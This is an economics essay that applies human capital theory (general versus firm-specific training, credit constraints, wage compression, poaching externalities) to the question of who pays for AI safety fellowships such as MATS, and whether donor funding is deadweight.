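# Human capital theory and the funding of AI safety training

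## AI safety training programmes and who pays for them

Human capital theory, a part of labour economics, treats training as an investment: someone bears a cost now so that a worker can produce more later. Economists use the theory to predict who will bear that cost. AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field has come to rely particularly on fellowships, which are fixed-term, usually paid research programmes in which a mentor trains a newcomer. Philanthropic donors pay for the largest of these programmes. Many of the people who finish them take jobs at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

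In the summer of 2023, Nina Panickssery became a fellow at MATS, a charity with offices in Berkeley and London, and worked there under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The fellowship led to a paper on steering the behaviour of Meta's Llama 2 model, and the paper later won an award at a leading conference on language technology. According to MATS's home page, Panickssery then joined Anthropic as a research scientist. Donors had covered the cost of the programme. Nobody outside Anthropic, and perhaps nobody inside it, can say whether the company would have paid for the same training if donors had not.

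Donors spend a good deal on AI safety training, and the effect of their money depends on whether a lab would have paid for the training without them. If it would have, the donation mostly saved a company money, but if not, the donation may have added a safety researcher who would otherwise have gone into another field.

### General and firm-specific training

Economists distinguish general training, which teaches skills that raise a worker's output at many employers, from firm-specific training, which teaches skills that raise output only at the employer that provides it. An employer who pays for general training risks the worker leaving and a rival getting the benefit, whereas firm-specific skills are worth nothing to a rival.

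Most of the skills a fellow learns are general. Designing an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, takes the same skill at a lab, a non-profit or a government institute. So does running an interpretability experiment, in which a researcher looks inside a model for the causes of its behaviour. Knowledge of a lab's codebase, by contrast, is specific to that lab. A researcher may spend months learning how the lab's training software fits together and what each internal tool does, and that knowledge loses nearly all its value when the researcher resigns.

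*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide for applicants, divides the skills a junior experimental researcher needs into research and engineering. Research includes understanding papers, finding good questions, designing experiments and noticing what the results leave out. Engineering means writing working code and setting up the infrastructure to run experiments. Neither set of skills is specific to one employer, and the tools are often public too. For example, one MATS research group prefers applicants who already know Inspect and ControlArena, software packages anyone can download to test models.

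Some training is partly general and partly specific to one employer. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, takes MATS fellows into its offices and matches them to projects that serve its research goals. A fellow there gets practice in mathematics that would be useful almost anywhere, and close knowledge of the centre's approach to explaining neural networks, which probably matters to few other employers. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several university groups have all hired MATS alumni. Training that so many employers will hire for is general in the economist's sense, or close to it.

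### How a fellowship works

MATS is the largest and best known of the programmes. Its summer 2026 cohort was its biggest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Fellows worked full time for twelve weeks. MATS offered each of them a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 budget for computing power, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipends and computing budgets for 120 fellows come to about $3.2 million, excluding housing, meals, travel and staff.

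*B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, reports that 2,203 people applied that summer, 804 reached the stage at which mentors read applications, mentors ranked 189, and 126 (5.7% of applicants) received offers. The main filter for the experimental track was a composite score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. MATS marked down research experience far from the projects on offer, but otherwise scored applicants on abilities that any research employer would want. A lab that later hires a fellow therefore benefits from this selection as well as from the training, and the two benefits are hard to separate.

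Once the programme starts, fellows working with the largest group of mentors attend a pitch session run by Anthropic. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere describe projects they want done. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences. From the second week, each fellow works on a project with the person who pitched it as main mentor. Mentors give at least an hour a week. A MATS research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help with planning and clear obstacles. Fellows normally submit a research plan around the middle of the programme, and they present their results at a symposium at the end.

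After the first twelve weeks, fellows can apply for a paid extension of six to twelve months, and roughly three-quarters of a cohort continue on one. Training therefore often lasts closer to a year than a summer, and donors spend more on a typical graduate than the twelve-week stipend.

The programme is also growing. *B1*'s companion analysis, *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, shows that completed applications rose from 1,184 for the sixth cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, though with some dips in between. In 2026 MATS added a ten-week autumn cohort and moved to three cohorts a year. For the twelve-week cohort starting in January 2027, it raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and set monthly compute budgets of up to $16,000 for technical fellows and up to $8,000 for the rest. MATS confirms on its application page that the stipend totals $19,200, which is 28% above the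 summer figure. Fellows can now choose among seven tracks, including experimental and theoretical research, policy, systems security, biosecurity and founding new organisations.

### Other programmes

Several smaller fellowships follow a similar pattern, most of them in Britain or the San Francisco Bay Area.

- LASR Labs, in London, puts people into small teams that take a technical safety project from first idea to publication in 13 weeks, with a stipend of £15,000, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).
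- Pivotal, also in London, offers nine weeks of mentored research in technical safety, governance and policy, or the overlap of AI and biology, and Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* gives the stipend as £6,000 to £8,000.
- The ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge runs for ten weeks and trains people in AI governance, technical governance and technical safety.
- GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance, pairs each fellow with a supervisor and lets the fellow settle on a topic after two weeks of exploration, as GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* explains.
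- The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, which its host Constellation describes as covering technical, governance, strategy and field-building projects, lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month, according to the listing *Astra Fellowship*.
- ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, teaches the skills that the research programmes tend to assume: deep learning, interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, in the summary of one online *Programs Directory*.
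- SPAR and AI Safety Camp run part-time projects, mostly online, for people who cannot leave a job or a degree.

MATS also offers a residency for researchers who already have their own research agenda. According to cleverhack, it lasts six to 24 months, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 residents annually. Pay at that level looks more like a research salary than a training grant, so human capital theory may not be the right framework for analysing it.

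Mentors largely decide what fellows learn. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg gathered the project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and described the projects as "more like a bet than a menu". When a mentor works at a frontier lab, the project partly reflects that lab's judgement about which research is worth pursuing, even if a donor pays the stipend.

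Labs also run their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

### The scale of the money

An estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. A single summer cohort at MATS makes up about a twentieth of that total. The estimate is rough because programmes differ in length and intensity, and one person can go through two of them.

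The main funder of AI safety training is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of its staff, says that its capacity-building team, which aims to bring more talented people into work on catastrophic risks, gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team spent less than this on AI safety training, and probably much less, because the total also covers career advice, conferences, student groups and other efforts to interest people in the field, and not all of it concerns AI.

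MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists about $20.9 million in cash donations to the programme for 2025, more than three times the 2024 total. About $20.0 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving and from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. The largest payment was $11.8 million in July. Part of this may pay for later years, so dividing the 2025 total by that year's number of fellows would give a misleading cost per fellow.

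Other recent grants are smaller. According to its grant list, Open Philanthropy gave the London Initiative for Safe AI $1,647,005 in general support in 2025. That organisation provides the workspace for LASR Labs and Pivotal's fellows, so the grant supports several training programmes but does not appear in their accounts.

No frontier lab appears among MATS's cash donors in 2024 or 2025. The companies gave credits and product access instead: an estimated $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in March 2026. Those sums are tiny compared with $20 million in a single year. The labs' most valuable contribution is their researchers' time, which a list of donations leaves out. Mentors give each fellow at least an hour a week for twelve weeks, and many give more. Their time is very expensive, so to the extent that labs let staff mentor during working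 hours, they already pay for some general training. The amount is hard to estimate because nobody publishes the hours.

### Market gap or deadweight

There are two ways to read this pattern of funding. According to the market-gap hypothesis, donors pay for training that nobody else would fund. Labs hesitate to train outsiders who could take their skills to a competitor, and the outsiders may not have enough savings to go several months without a salary. Without donations, too few people would be trained, even where the benefit far exceeded the cost. If this hypothesis is right, a cut in donations should leave the field with fewer trained researchers, because labs would not fund the lost places. Labs should also be spending most of their training budgets on firm-specific skills and on people they already employ. Applicants who narrowly miss a fellowship should often fail to find comparable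 training and move into other careers.

A competing explanation is that donors pay for training the labs would have bought themselves. Economists call such spending deadweight. If this explanation is right, labs need safety researchers badly enough to train them at their own expense, and hold back only because charities do it for them. One would then expect labs to pay for general training wherever donors do not, and to expand their own programmes if philanthropic ones shrank. Applicants who narrowly missed a place should still end up in similar jobs, perhaps a few months later and through a lab's own fellowship or an ordinary junior post.

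Both hypotheses predict that labs will hire many fellows, so a programme's placement rate, the figure it is most likely to advertise, cannot distinguish between them. Evidence about people who did not get the training, or about what labs do when nobody else pays for it, would distinguish between the hypotheses.

A programme may train some fellows who would have received equivalent training anyway and others who would not. Deadweight is the share *d* of fellows in the first group. If a place costs *c*, the donor pays *c* / (1 − *d*) for each additional person trained. MATS spent $27,000 per fellow on stipend and compute in summer 2026. Counting only that spending, each additional trained researcher costs $27,000 with no deadweight, $54,000 at 50% deadweight and $135,000 at 80%.

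The deadweight share of a grant probably also varies from fellow to fellow. It could be most of the grant for a strong engineer whom a lab already wants to hire, since the lab has the most reason to pay for that person's training. MATS's selection process is good at finding such people. The share could be almost zero for someone who will go on to advise a government or join a small non-profit, because a lab has much less reason to pay for that training and those employers can rarely afford to run a year of it themselves.

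## Why trainees pay for general skills in a competitive labour market

According to Acemoglu and Pischke's *Beyond Becker* (1999), the economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that firms have too little incentive to train workers, because trained workers can quit and use their skills for another employer. Economists call the benefit to that later employer a poaching externality.

Pigou discussed a similar problem on farms in *The Economics of Welfare*. A tenant who must hand the land back at the end of a lease has little reason to improve it, and near the end often takes so much out of the soil that yields stay low for years. An employer who pays for general training is in much the same position, because the worker owns the skill and can leave with it. Pigou concluded that the problem disappears completely only if the landowner also makes the investments, but he added that small farmers who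 own their land often struggle to raise money for large improvements. Similarly, the training problem disappears completely only if workers pay for their own general training, and they often struggle to raise the money.

### Becker's correction

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, argued that workers in a competitive market would still get general training, even though a firm would lose money by paying for it, because they can pay for it themselves. Nobody can use a skill without the consent of the worker who has it, so the worker collects the return and has a reason to bear the cost.

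For example, a firm might pay $30,000 for training that raises a worker's output by $20,000 a year for three years at any employer in the industry. The firm hopes to recover the $30,000 by raising the worker's wage by only $10,000 a year and keeping the other $10,000. But a rival can offer a raise of $11,000 and still make $9,000 a year. Firms keep outbidding each other until the raise reaches the full $20,000, so the firm that paid for the training recovers nothing.

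Acemoglu (2024), in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lectures 7-9*, a set of slides for an MIT course, explains that Pigou's mistake was to leave out the worker's own incentive to invest. The worker in the example gains 60 over three years and should be glad to pay 30 for the training. Workers usually pay by accepting a lower wage during training. A worker who could produce 50 a year untrained would earn 20 in the training year and 70 in each of the next three. That adds up to 230 over four years, compared with 200 without training.

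In Becker's notation, the wage during training is

*W*₀ = *MP*₀′ − *C*

where *MP*₀′ is what the worker could have produced without stopping to train, and *C* is the full cost of training, including the output lost while the worker learns. The firm's return is the sum of the later gaps between output and pay, discounted at the interest rate *i*:

*G* = Σ (*MP*ₜ − *W*ₜ) / (1 + *i*)ᵗ

Competition for trained workers makes *W*ₜ equal *MP*ₜ in every later year, so *G* is zero and the worker pays all of *C*. The worker also has to discount the gains, which come after the cost. In the example, the worker still gains overall at any borrowing rate below about 45% a year.

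Competition also determines how much training firms offer. If a firm offers too little, a rival can attract its recruits by offering more training at a correspondingly lower starting wage. Acemoglu shows that this continues until the last dollar spent on training adds one dollar to later output, which is the amount of training an all-knowing planner would choose. In this model, turnover causes no shortfall in training. Acemoglu's examples of people who seem to pay for training through lower wages include securities brokers who work for close to the minimum wage until they qualify, and assistant professors who go to Harvard although other departments would pay them more.

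On Becker's account, if trainees would otherwise pay for general training, a donor who funds it saves money for the trainees. Labs save nothing, because they still have to pay graduates the full market wage. The donation could be entirely deadweight, since the trainees would have found a way to pay without it. Labs would gain only if subsidised training produced enough extra researchers to hold down salaries.

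The US military was Becker's example of an organisation that pays for general training anyway. It taught people to fly and to repair machines, then paid them less than civilian employers would. Recruits signed up readily for skilled jobs and often left when their first term ended. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots at the time had received much of their training in the armed forces. Donor-funded fellowships are similar, except that the charities running them never expected to keep most of their graduates. Becker also predicted that many people would seek training wherever somebody else paid for it. A free and well-regarded programme should attract many applicants, so heavy demand for places at MATS is weak evidence that applicants could not have paid.

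### Why employers and workers share the cost of firm-specific training

Firm-specific training, such as knowledge of a lab's internal code, doesn't raise a worker's market wage, because rivals have no reason to bid for it. If the training in the same example were firm-specific, the extra 20 a year would exist only at the firm that gave it. A firm that paid the whole 30 and kept the whole 60 would risk a loss, because a worker on the ordinary market wage loses nothing by quitting. If the worker quit after a year, the firm would have spent 30 and got back 20. If the worker paid the 30 and received the gains instead, the firm could lay the worker off after a year, leaving the worker with a loss of 10.

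Becker's solution is for both sides to have something to lose. The firm pays trained workers more than they could earn elsewhere, which makes them less likely to quit. Higher pay then attracts more trainees than the firm wants, so the firm passes some of the cost on to them. With an even split, each side pays 15 and collects 10 a year, and each loses 10 for every year by which the job ends early. Becker writes the firm's share of the return as *a*, which gives

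*W*₀ = *MP*₀′ − (1 − *a*)*C*

so that workers pay the same fraction of the cost as they collect of the return. The actual split depends on how strongly quitting responds to wages and layoffs respond to profits, among other things. With general training, *a* falls to zero and the earlier equation returns.

Most training teaches both general and firm-specific skills, and Becker expected employers to pay a larger share of the cost when more of the training is specific. By this account, a lab should pay much of the cost of teaching new staff its own systems, but little or none of the cost of teaching an outsider to design evaluations. A lab that declines to fund a fellowship may therefore be acting as Becker would predict, even if the training is well worth having. Its refusal alone does not establish a funding gap, because the trainee might still pay.

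This argument assumes that competition among employers raises a trained worker's pay by the full value of the training. If pay rises by less, which economists call wage compression, an employer can keep part of the gain and may choose to pay for the training.

### When trainees cannot pay

In Becker's market, training falls short only if something stops trainees from buying it. They may lack the money, or a wage floor may prevent employers from charging them through lower pay. They may also be too unsure of the return, or unable to hold the trainer to a promise.

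**Credit constraints.** A worker who needs 25 to live on cannot take the job in the example at a wage of 20 without savings or a loan. Banks are reluctant to lend against skills because they cannot repossess them. Acemoglu represents this by letting each dollar the worker invests cost *p* dollars. With perfect credit *p* is 1, and for someone who cannot borrow at all it is effectively infinite. The training in the example costs 30 and returns 60, so it stops being worthwhile once *p* passes 2. If training costs more than the trainee can produce during it, even a wage of zero will not cover the cost.

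Some AI safety fellows already pay for training in the way Becker described, by forgoing salary. An engineer on $150,000 a year gave up about $34,600 over twelve weeks. The $15,000 summer stipend from MATS left the engineer contributing almost $20,000, less the value of free housing and meals. A student who would otherwise have earned $8,000 that summer received $7,000 more from the stipend, and so contributed nothing in forgone pay.

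The engineer can probably live on savings for three months. A parent with a mortgage may be unable to, even with the stipend, and a recent graduate who supports relatives may have no savings. Later salaries do not help them if nobody will lend against that income now. A fellow who went on to earn what the MATS residency pays might be able to manage a debt of $50,000, but the difficulty is borrowing the money beforehand.

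Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, traced the supposed shortage of training to workers' ignorance or their limited access to credit. He thought the efficient remedy was to improve the credit market directly, through loan insurance, subsidies or better information. A fellowship stipend is a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one, because MATS offers the same amount to people with and without savings. A fellow who would have taken part unpaid did not need the stipend to train. Little information seems to be published on fellows' savings or dependants, so we can only guess how many could not afford to train without a stipend. If lack of cash were the only obstacle, a loan would be enough, and donors could train more people with the same money.

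Trainees who cannot pay at the start can sometimes pay later through lower wages. *Investment in Human Capital under Endogenous Asymmetric Information* (Bar-Isaac and Leaver, 2021) models a firm that helps poorly matched workers leave by telling other employers how able they are, but discloses nothing about the ability of those it wants to keep. Rivals cannot tell how good the retained workers are and bid less for them, so the firm can pay them less after training and recover its costs, as long as training is not too expensive. Bar-Isaac and Leaver see something like this in law and consulting firms, which often help departing staff find new jobs. An AI safety fellowship can hardly use this method, because fellows make their work public, so any lab can judge them, and the charity that trained them usually does not employ them afterwards.

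A legal minimum wage acts much like a credit constraint. If the law requires 25 and the training job can pay only 20, the firm either absorbs the difference or does not offer the job. The legal minimum probably matters little for the larger fellowships at present. Spread over 40 hours a week, the summer 2026 MATS stipend comes to about $31 an hour, and Pivotal's to roughly £17 to £22. In practice, the cost of living in Berkeley or London sets the minimum. A programme that removed its stipend would mainly lose applicants who could not afford the rent, who may not be the weakest ones.

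A wage floor could matter more if a lab tried to charge beginners for their training through lower wages, because senior researchers' time is expensive. A mentor who costs a lab $1 million a year costs about $500 an hour, or $6,000 for an hour a week over twelve weeks. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* mentions four-year packages of $100 million. At that extreme, a researcher would cost $12,500 an hour, or $150,000 for the same twelve hours, which few beginners could pay through a lower wage. Most mentors cost far less, but the lab would also have to pay for computing power and staff.

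The worker in the example gains 60 for certain. If only half of trainees got the higher wage, the expected gain would be 30, the same as the cost, and a cautious person would refuse. A donor or lab that trains a hundred people can average out the failures, but a trainee has only one career. Becker thought that people investing in their own skills were more impulsive than investors in physical capital, and more likely to make mistakes.

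In AI safety this problem is probably worst for people who have not yet shown that they can do research. Someone admitted to MATS has beaten most other applicants and has good reason to expect a return on their training. Someone considering a first bootcamp has much less evidence that they will be good at the work, and might not want to borrow even on generous terms. If so, subsidies make more difference at the earliest stages than at the most selective programmes. Demand for particular skills may also change within a year or two, which adds risk at every stage.

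A trainee who accepts low pay in return for training has to trust the employer to provide it, because courts cannot easily observe whether it did. Acemoglu describes a firm that promises training, hires people at low pay and then does not train them. Workers who foresee this refuse the pay cut, so the firm has no reason to train them, and the market provides too little training, as Pigou expected.

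Fellowships seem to handle this fairly well. MATS tells applicants how much mentoring and computing power to expect, and it runs cohort after cohort, so a reputation for poor mentoring would drive applicants away. Some abuse is still possible, since fellows usually work on projects their mentors proposed, and a mentor may care more about the result than about what the fellow learns. Fellows, for their part, cannot easily make a binding promise to stay in safety research in return for their training.

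Even without these four problems, trainees would buy only the training that raised their own pay. Pigou thought fundamental scientific research was the most important kind of investment whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for it. Safety research is similar if it lowers the risk of a disaster for everyone. A person who could earn far more by making models more capable has too little financial reason to learn safety instead. This is a stronger argument for donations than the fear of poaching, and it would hold even if every trainee had savings. But it supports paying for safety jobs as much as for safety training, since a graduate can take the skills to better-paid work elsewhere.

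### AI and the work that used to pay for training

The economist Luis Garicano has argued in Silicon Continent that AI is breaking the arrangement by which many juniors paid for their training, a problem he calls the "AI Becker problem". He gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate accepts less pay than the work is worth and learns the trade while doing it. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm can no longer bill for the associate's work and has less reason to hire one.

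Garicano credits Becker with the view that companies underinvest in general training because rivals poach, which is closer to the argument Becker was answering. But Becker's equation fits the new part of the problem, AI's effect on beginners' work, well. In the worked example, the trainee could produce 50 a year and accepted 20 during training. If AI cuts the value of a beginner's work to 25, the training wage becomes −5, so the trainee would have to pay the firm. The training still costs 30 and, provided the skill keeps its value, still returns 60, so it is as good an investment as before. However, the trainee now needs cash to make it, so access to credit becomes a constraint.

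Whether training survives also depends on how AI affects experts' productivity. In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and Luis Rayo model a career in which juniors do menial tasks in exchange for training. In their model, careers are at least as profitable as they were before AI if a fully trained worker produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Below that level, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the career unviable. Rayo described the outcome to Kellogg Insight (2026) as a race between two effects, one that reduces the profit from an apprenticeship and one that increases it.

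A fall in junior hiring need not mean a lasting shortage of experts. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways AI could reduce junior hiring. If AI mainly makes workers more productive, firms may freeze junior hiring temporarily, then run short of senior staff and hire juniors heavily again. People who enter during the freeze become a "lost cohort" with fewer chances to learn. If AI mainly helps juniors learn faster, firms permanently need fewer of them to replace senior staff. Donors could reasonably pay to support people during a freeze, but in the second case they might keep funding training places the field no longer needs.

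Research training has some of the features that worry Garicano. A MATS mentor may give an hour a week and in return get a junior who works full-time on the mentor's own idea for twelve weeks. Coding agents can now run many of the experiments a beginner would once have run, so the mentor gains less from the exchange. The cash cost of a place is also rising. Under MATS's monthly limits for 2027, a technical fellow could use up to $48,000 of computing power over three months, four times the summer 2026 budget. Few people could pay for that themselves, and the stipend and mentoring cost extra.

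On the other hand, a researcher who can choose good questions and notice when an agent's results are wrong may now direct far more work than before. That makes training, and the time mentors spend on it, more valuable. Fellows also practise these skills from the start, whereas a junior lawyer might review contracts for years before advising a client. On balance, AI probably widens the gap in research training, because beginners' work offsets less of the cost of training them, but there is no good measure yet of how much. Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships, which suggests that the largest labs still find beginners worth training. The problem is likely to be worse at small non-profits, which have less money to support someone who may produce little of use for a year.

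## When employers pay for skills that rivals can use

*The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) showed that an employer may pay for skills that any rival could use when wages are compressed, meaning that training raises a worker's pay by less than the training is worth. This can happen even if the worker could afford to pay for the training.

### The gap between output and pay

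Let *t* be the amount of general training a worker has had, *f*(*t*) the worker's output and *w*(*t*) the worker's pay. The employer keeps the gap:

*D*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − *w*(*t*)

Training a worker to level *t* costs *c*(*t*). An employer who bears the whole cost earns *D*(*t*) − *c*(*t*), so it keeps adding training until the next unit costs as much as it adds to the gap:

*D*′(*t*) = *f*′(*t*) − *w*′(*t*) = *c*′(*t*)

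Acemoglu and Pischke assume that the first small amount of training costs almost nothing. The employer then pays for some training if *D*, the gap between a worker's output and pay, rises with the amount of training *t*, and for none if *D* is flat. In Becker's market, pay equals output at every level of training, so *D* is always zero.

An employer gains from paying for training only if the training widens the gap between what a worker produces and what the worker is paid, however large that gap already is. In the running example (in thousands of dollars), an untrained worker produces 50 a year and a trained one 70. An employer who pays everyone 10 less than they produce earns 10 from either worker, so it would waste any money it spent on training. An employer who pays an untrained worker 50 and a trained one 62 earns nothing from the untrained worker and 8 a year from the trained one. It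 would spend up to 24 on training someone who was certain to stay for three years.

Pay depends partly on what the worker could earn elsewhere. Call that outside wage *v*(*t*), and suppose some obstacle keeps it below *f*(*t*). The worker and the employer then have a surplus to bargain over, and if the worker gets a share *β* of it, pay is

*w*(*t*) = *v*(*t*) + *β*[*f*(*t*) − *v*(*t*)]

If there is also a chance *q* that the two part ways after training, the employer trains until

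(1 − *q*)(1 − *β*)[*f*′(*t*) − *v*′(*t*)] = *c*′(*t*)

An employer therefore spends less on training when turnover is high, when workers bargain well, and when outside pay follows skill closely. It also generally provides less training than the ideal amount, where *f*′(*t*) = *c*′(*t*), because it counts only its own share of the return.

So far the worker has paid nothing toward training. If the worker and the employer each decide separately how much to spend, whichever wants more training pays for all of it, because the other has no reason to add to it. If employers instead compete for recruits by offering packages of training and starting pay, the worker and the employer share the cost. Each employer expects to profit from its trained workers later, and competition forces it to give that profit to recruits at the start. Credit constraints do not explain why employers pay in any of these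 cases. In Becker's market, an employer would not pay to train even a penniless worker, since it could never recover the money.

### Why outside pay lags behind skill

Moving costs produce wage compression only if they rise with skill. If every worker would lose 10 by changing cities, each will accept 10 less to stay, with or without training. The employer makes the same extra profit either way, so it has no reason to train them.

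In Acemoglu and Pischke's model of job search, training raises a worker's output by more than it raises the income they can expect after quitting. A worker who quits finds a new employer with probability *p* and gets a share *β* of what they produce there. Otherwise they live on unemployment benefit. If *p* is 0.9, *β* is 0.6 and benefit doesn't vary with skill, training that adds 20 to output adds only 10.8 to expected income after quitting. This is because skilled workers lose more than unskilled workers by being out of work, and the next employer takes its share of a larger output.

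Having few employers can have the same effect. Becker noted, in a passage Acemoglu and Pischke quote, that with a single buyer of labour all training is in effect firm-specific. But two employers may be enough to restore competition. If a second firm makes a trained worker an offer, the two firms can bid against each other until pay reaches the full value of the worker's output. In the search model rivals don't make such offers, because finding trained workers is expensive and a bidding war would leave no profit to cover the expense. Competition therefore depends on how readily employers approach each other's staff, and the number of employers is only a rough guide to that.

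A skilled worker may also be more productive at one employer than at its rivals. Acemoglu and Pischke consider a firm with more equipment than others, which rivals cannot easily match. If the equipment makes skill more productive, training raises output at that firm by more than it raises the pay rivals would offer. Firm-specific knowledge can have the same effect. Suppose better experimental technique adds 20 a year to a researcher's output at most labs, but 28 at the lab whose software the researcher already knows. Rivals bid pay up by 20, which leaves 8 for the lab and the researcher to divide. This gain exists only if the two kinds of skill reinforce each other. If their effects just added together, the lab would earn the same from the researcher's knowledge of its software however good the researcher's technique was, and would have no reason to pay for training in technique.

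Rules about pay can also compress wages. Acemoglu and Pischke describe a union that sets one wage for all its members regardless of skill, so the firm keeps every extra dollar of output. The firm then trains the ideal amount, although the union sets the wage high enough to take all the firm's profit. Pay bands at a large company could work a little like this, at least until someone in the band gets an outside offer.

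### When only the current employer knows who is able

A firm learns a good deal about people while it trains them, and its rivals may not. Acemoglu and Pischke (1998) argued in *Why Do Firms Train?* that this gives the firm some power over pay and a reason to train. Their 1999 paper contains a short version of the argument.

Suppose an employer trains 100 people, finds that 50 of them cannot do the work, and lets those 50 go. Ten of the able workers also leave for personal reasons. Rivals see 60 trained people looking for jobs and cannot tell which ten are able, so they offer each of them a sixth of what an able worker would produce. The employer can keep its remaining 40 workers by matching that offer. For every extra dollar that training adds to an able worker's output, outside pay rises by about 17 cents, and the employer keeps the other 83 cents on each of the 40. A rival that offered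 more would attract only workers who produce less than it pays them, because the employer would match the offer for anyone worth more.

The argument holds only if able people gain more from training than others do. If training added the same amount to everyone's output, the pay other employers offer would rise by that amount. The employer would still profit from knowing who was able, but training would not increase that profit.

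The same market can settle into either of two equilibria. *Beyond Becker* illustrates this with a model in which a quarter of workers have no ability and training multiplies an able worker's output by 2.2. In the high-quit equilibrium, employers provide no training and 86% of able workers quit. In the low-quit equilibrium, employers train and only 5% of able workers quit. If able workers quit often, rivals think job changers are likely to be able and pay them well, so more able workers quit, and an employer that had trained them would lose most of its investment. If few able workers quit, rivals suspect that job changers lack ability and make them low offers, so able workers stay.

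In the model, the high-quit equilibrium is better once training becomes expensive enough, because people who change jobs can find work that suits them, and this benefit then outweighs the value of the training. *Beyond Becker* compares the high-quit equilibrium to the United States, where the median man held six jobs in his first ten years of work, and the low-quit one to Germany, where he held one or two.

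Rivals may also be unable to tell how much somebody has learned, an idea Acemoglu and Pischke credit to the economists Eliakim Katz and Adrian Ziderman. A certificate that proves a skill to outsiders, such as a place on a well-known fellowship, therefore removes the employer's reason to pay for teaching it.

Employers have some choice about what outsiders learn of their workers' ability. In Bar-Isaac and Leaver's model, concealing ability is useful only when training costs more than workers can pay for by accepting lower starting wages.

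### The poaching externality

Wage compression gives the employer a reason to pay, but it also creates a problem that Becker's market does not have. Suppose the training in the running example raises pay by 12 of the 20 it adds to output each year, at any employer. Half of trainees leave after the first year. The 60 that the training produces over three years then divides as follows:

| Who gains | Calculation | Expected gain |
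|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 12 a year for three years | 36 |
| Employer who trained them | 8 in the first year, then an even chance of 16 more | 16 |
| Next employer | An even chance of 16 | 8 |
| Total | | 60 |

If the training costs 55, it is worth having because its total benefit is 60, but it does not happen. The trainee and the first employer together gain only 52, so no agreement between them can cover the cost. The other 8 goes to a company that took no part in their decision. Economists associate this version of the poaching externality with Margaret Stevens, who studied skills useful to some other employers but not all.

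Acemoglu (1997), in *Training and Innovation in an Imperfect Labour Market*, derived the general rule. If workers change employer with probability *s* and get a share *β* of the value of their skills at the next one, then each dollar of later output is worth only

(1 − *s*) + *sβ*

to the worker and the current employer together. In the example this comes to 80 cents from the second year on. Letting the worker borrow doesn't help, and neither does making the worker pay a penalty for leaving, since the penalty only moves money between the two people who are already at the table. In Pigou's version the first employer loses what the worker gains by quitting. Here even a perfect contract between the two leaves out the next employer.

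A contract that bound the next employer to compensate the one that paid for the training would work. Acemoglu's example is the transfer fee in European football, which a player's new club pays to the old one. Until the Bosman case of 1995, clubs could charge the fee even for players whose contracts had run out. Ordinary employers can't write such a contract, partly because nobody knows at the time of training who the next employer will be.

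The externality affects what a donor's grant buys. If the training costs 55, a grant of slightly more than 3 is enough to make it happen. The training is still additional if a donor pays the full 55, but about 52 of that replaces money the trainee and the employer would have put in. If the training costs 30, they go ahead without a grant. Because employers compete for recruits, the employer would put in the 16 it expects to gain, and the trainee would put in the remaining 14. The wage during training would then be 36, instead of 20 in Becker's version, so a worker who needs 25 to live on could take the job. Wage compression can therefore solve part of the credit problem that stipends address.

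It also changes who benefits from a donation. If a charity provides the training, employers still collect 8 a year from the graduates, or 24 of the 60 over three years, whereas in Becker's market they collected nothing.

Acemoglu adds a coordination problem. Firms adopt a new technology only if they expect to find people who can use it, and people learn to use it only if they expect enough firms to have it, so a market can get stuck without the technology or the skills. Something similar might happen in a young research field, where organisations don't open posts because there are few candidates, and people don't train because there are few posts. In that case a temporary subsidy could have a lasting effect, though the need for it would probably fade as the field grew.

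### Skill weights

The economist Edward Lazear proposed another reason why general skills may not be fully general in practice. In his skill-weights model, every skill is useful at many firms, but firms use them in different proportions. His example was a start-up that writes tax software and needs people who know both tax law and programming. Many employers want one of these skills, but few want both.

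With two skills, *A* and *B*, a worker's output at firm *i* is

*λᵢA* + (1 − *λᵢ*)*B*

where *λᵢ* is the weight the firm puts on the first skill. Suppose a lab puts a weight of 0.8 on interpretability and 0.2 on engineering, and teaches a researcher 25 units of interpretability. Output at the lab rises by 20. At a rival with a weight of 0.4 it would rise by only 10, so the rival's best offer rises by 10. The lab can keep part of the difference, and may be willing to pay part of the cost. If the lab had taught 20 units of each skill, output would have risen by 20 at every firm whatever its weights, and the training would have been completely general.

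The more employers there are, the closer the best outside offer is likely to come to what the researcher produces now, and the closer the market gets to the one Becker described. Among ten rivals, for example, there may be one with a weight of 0.72, whose offer would rise by 18. *Beyond Becker* mentions a similar argument by the economist John Bishop, that each skill may be general while the mix of skills is specific to one firm.

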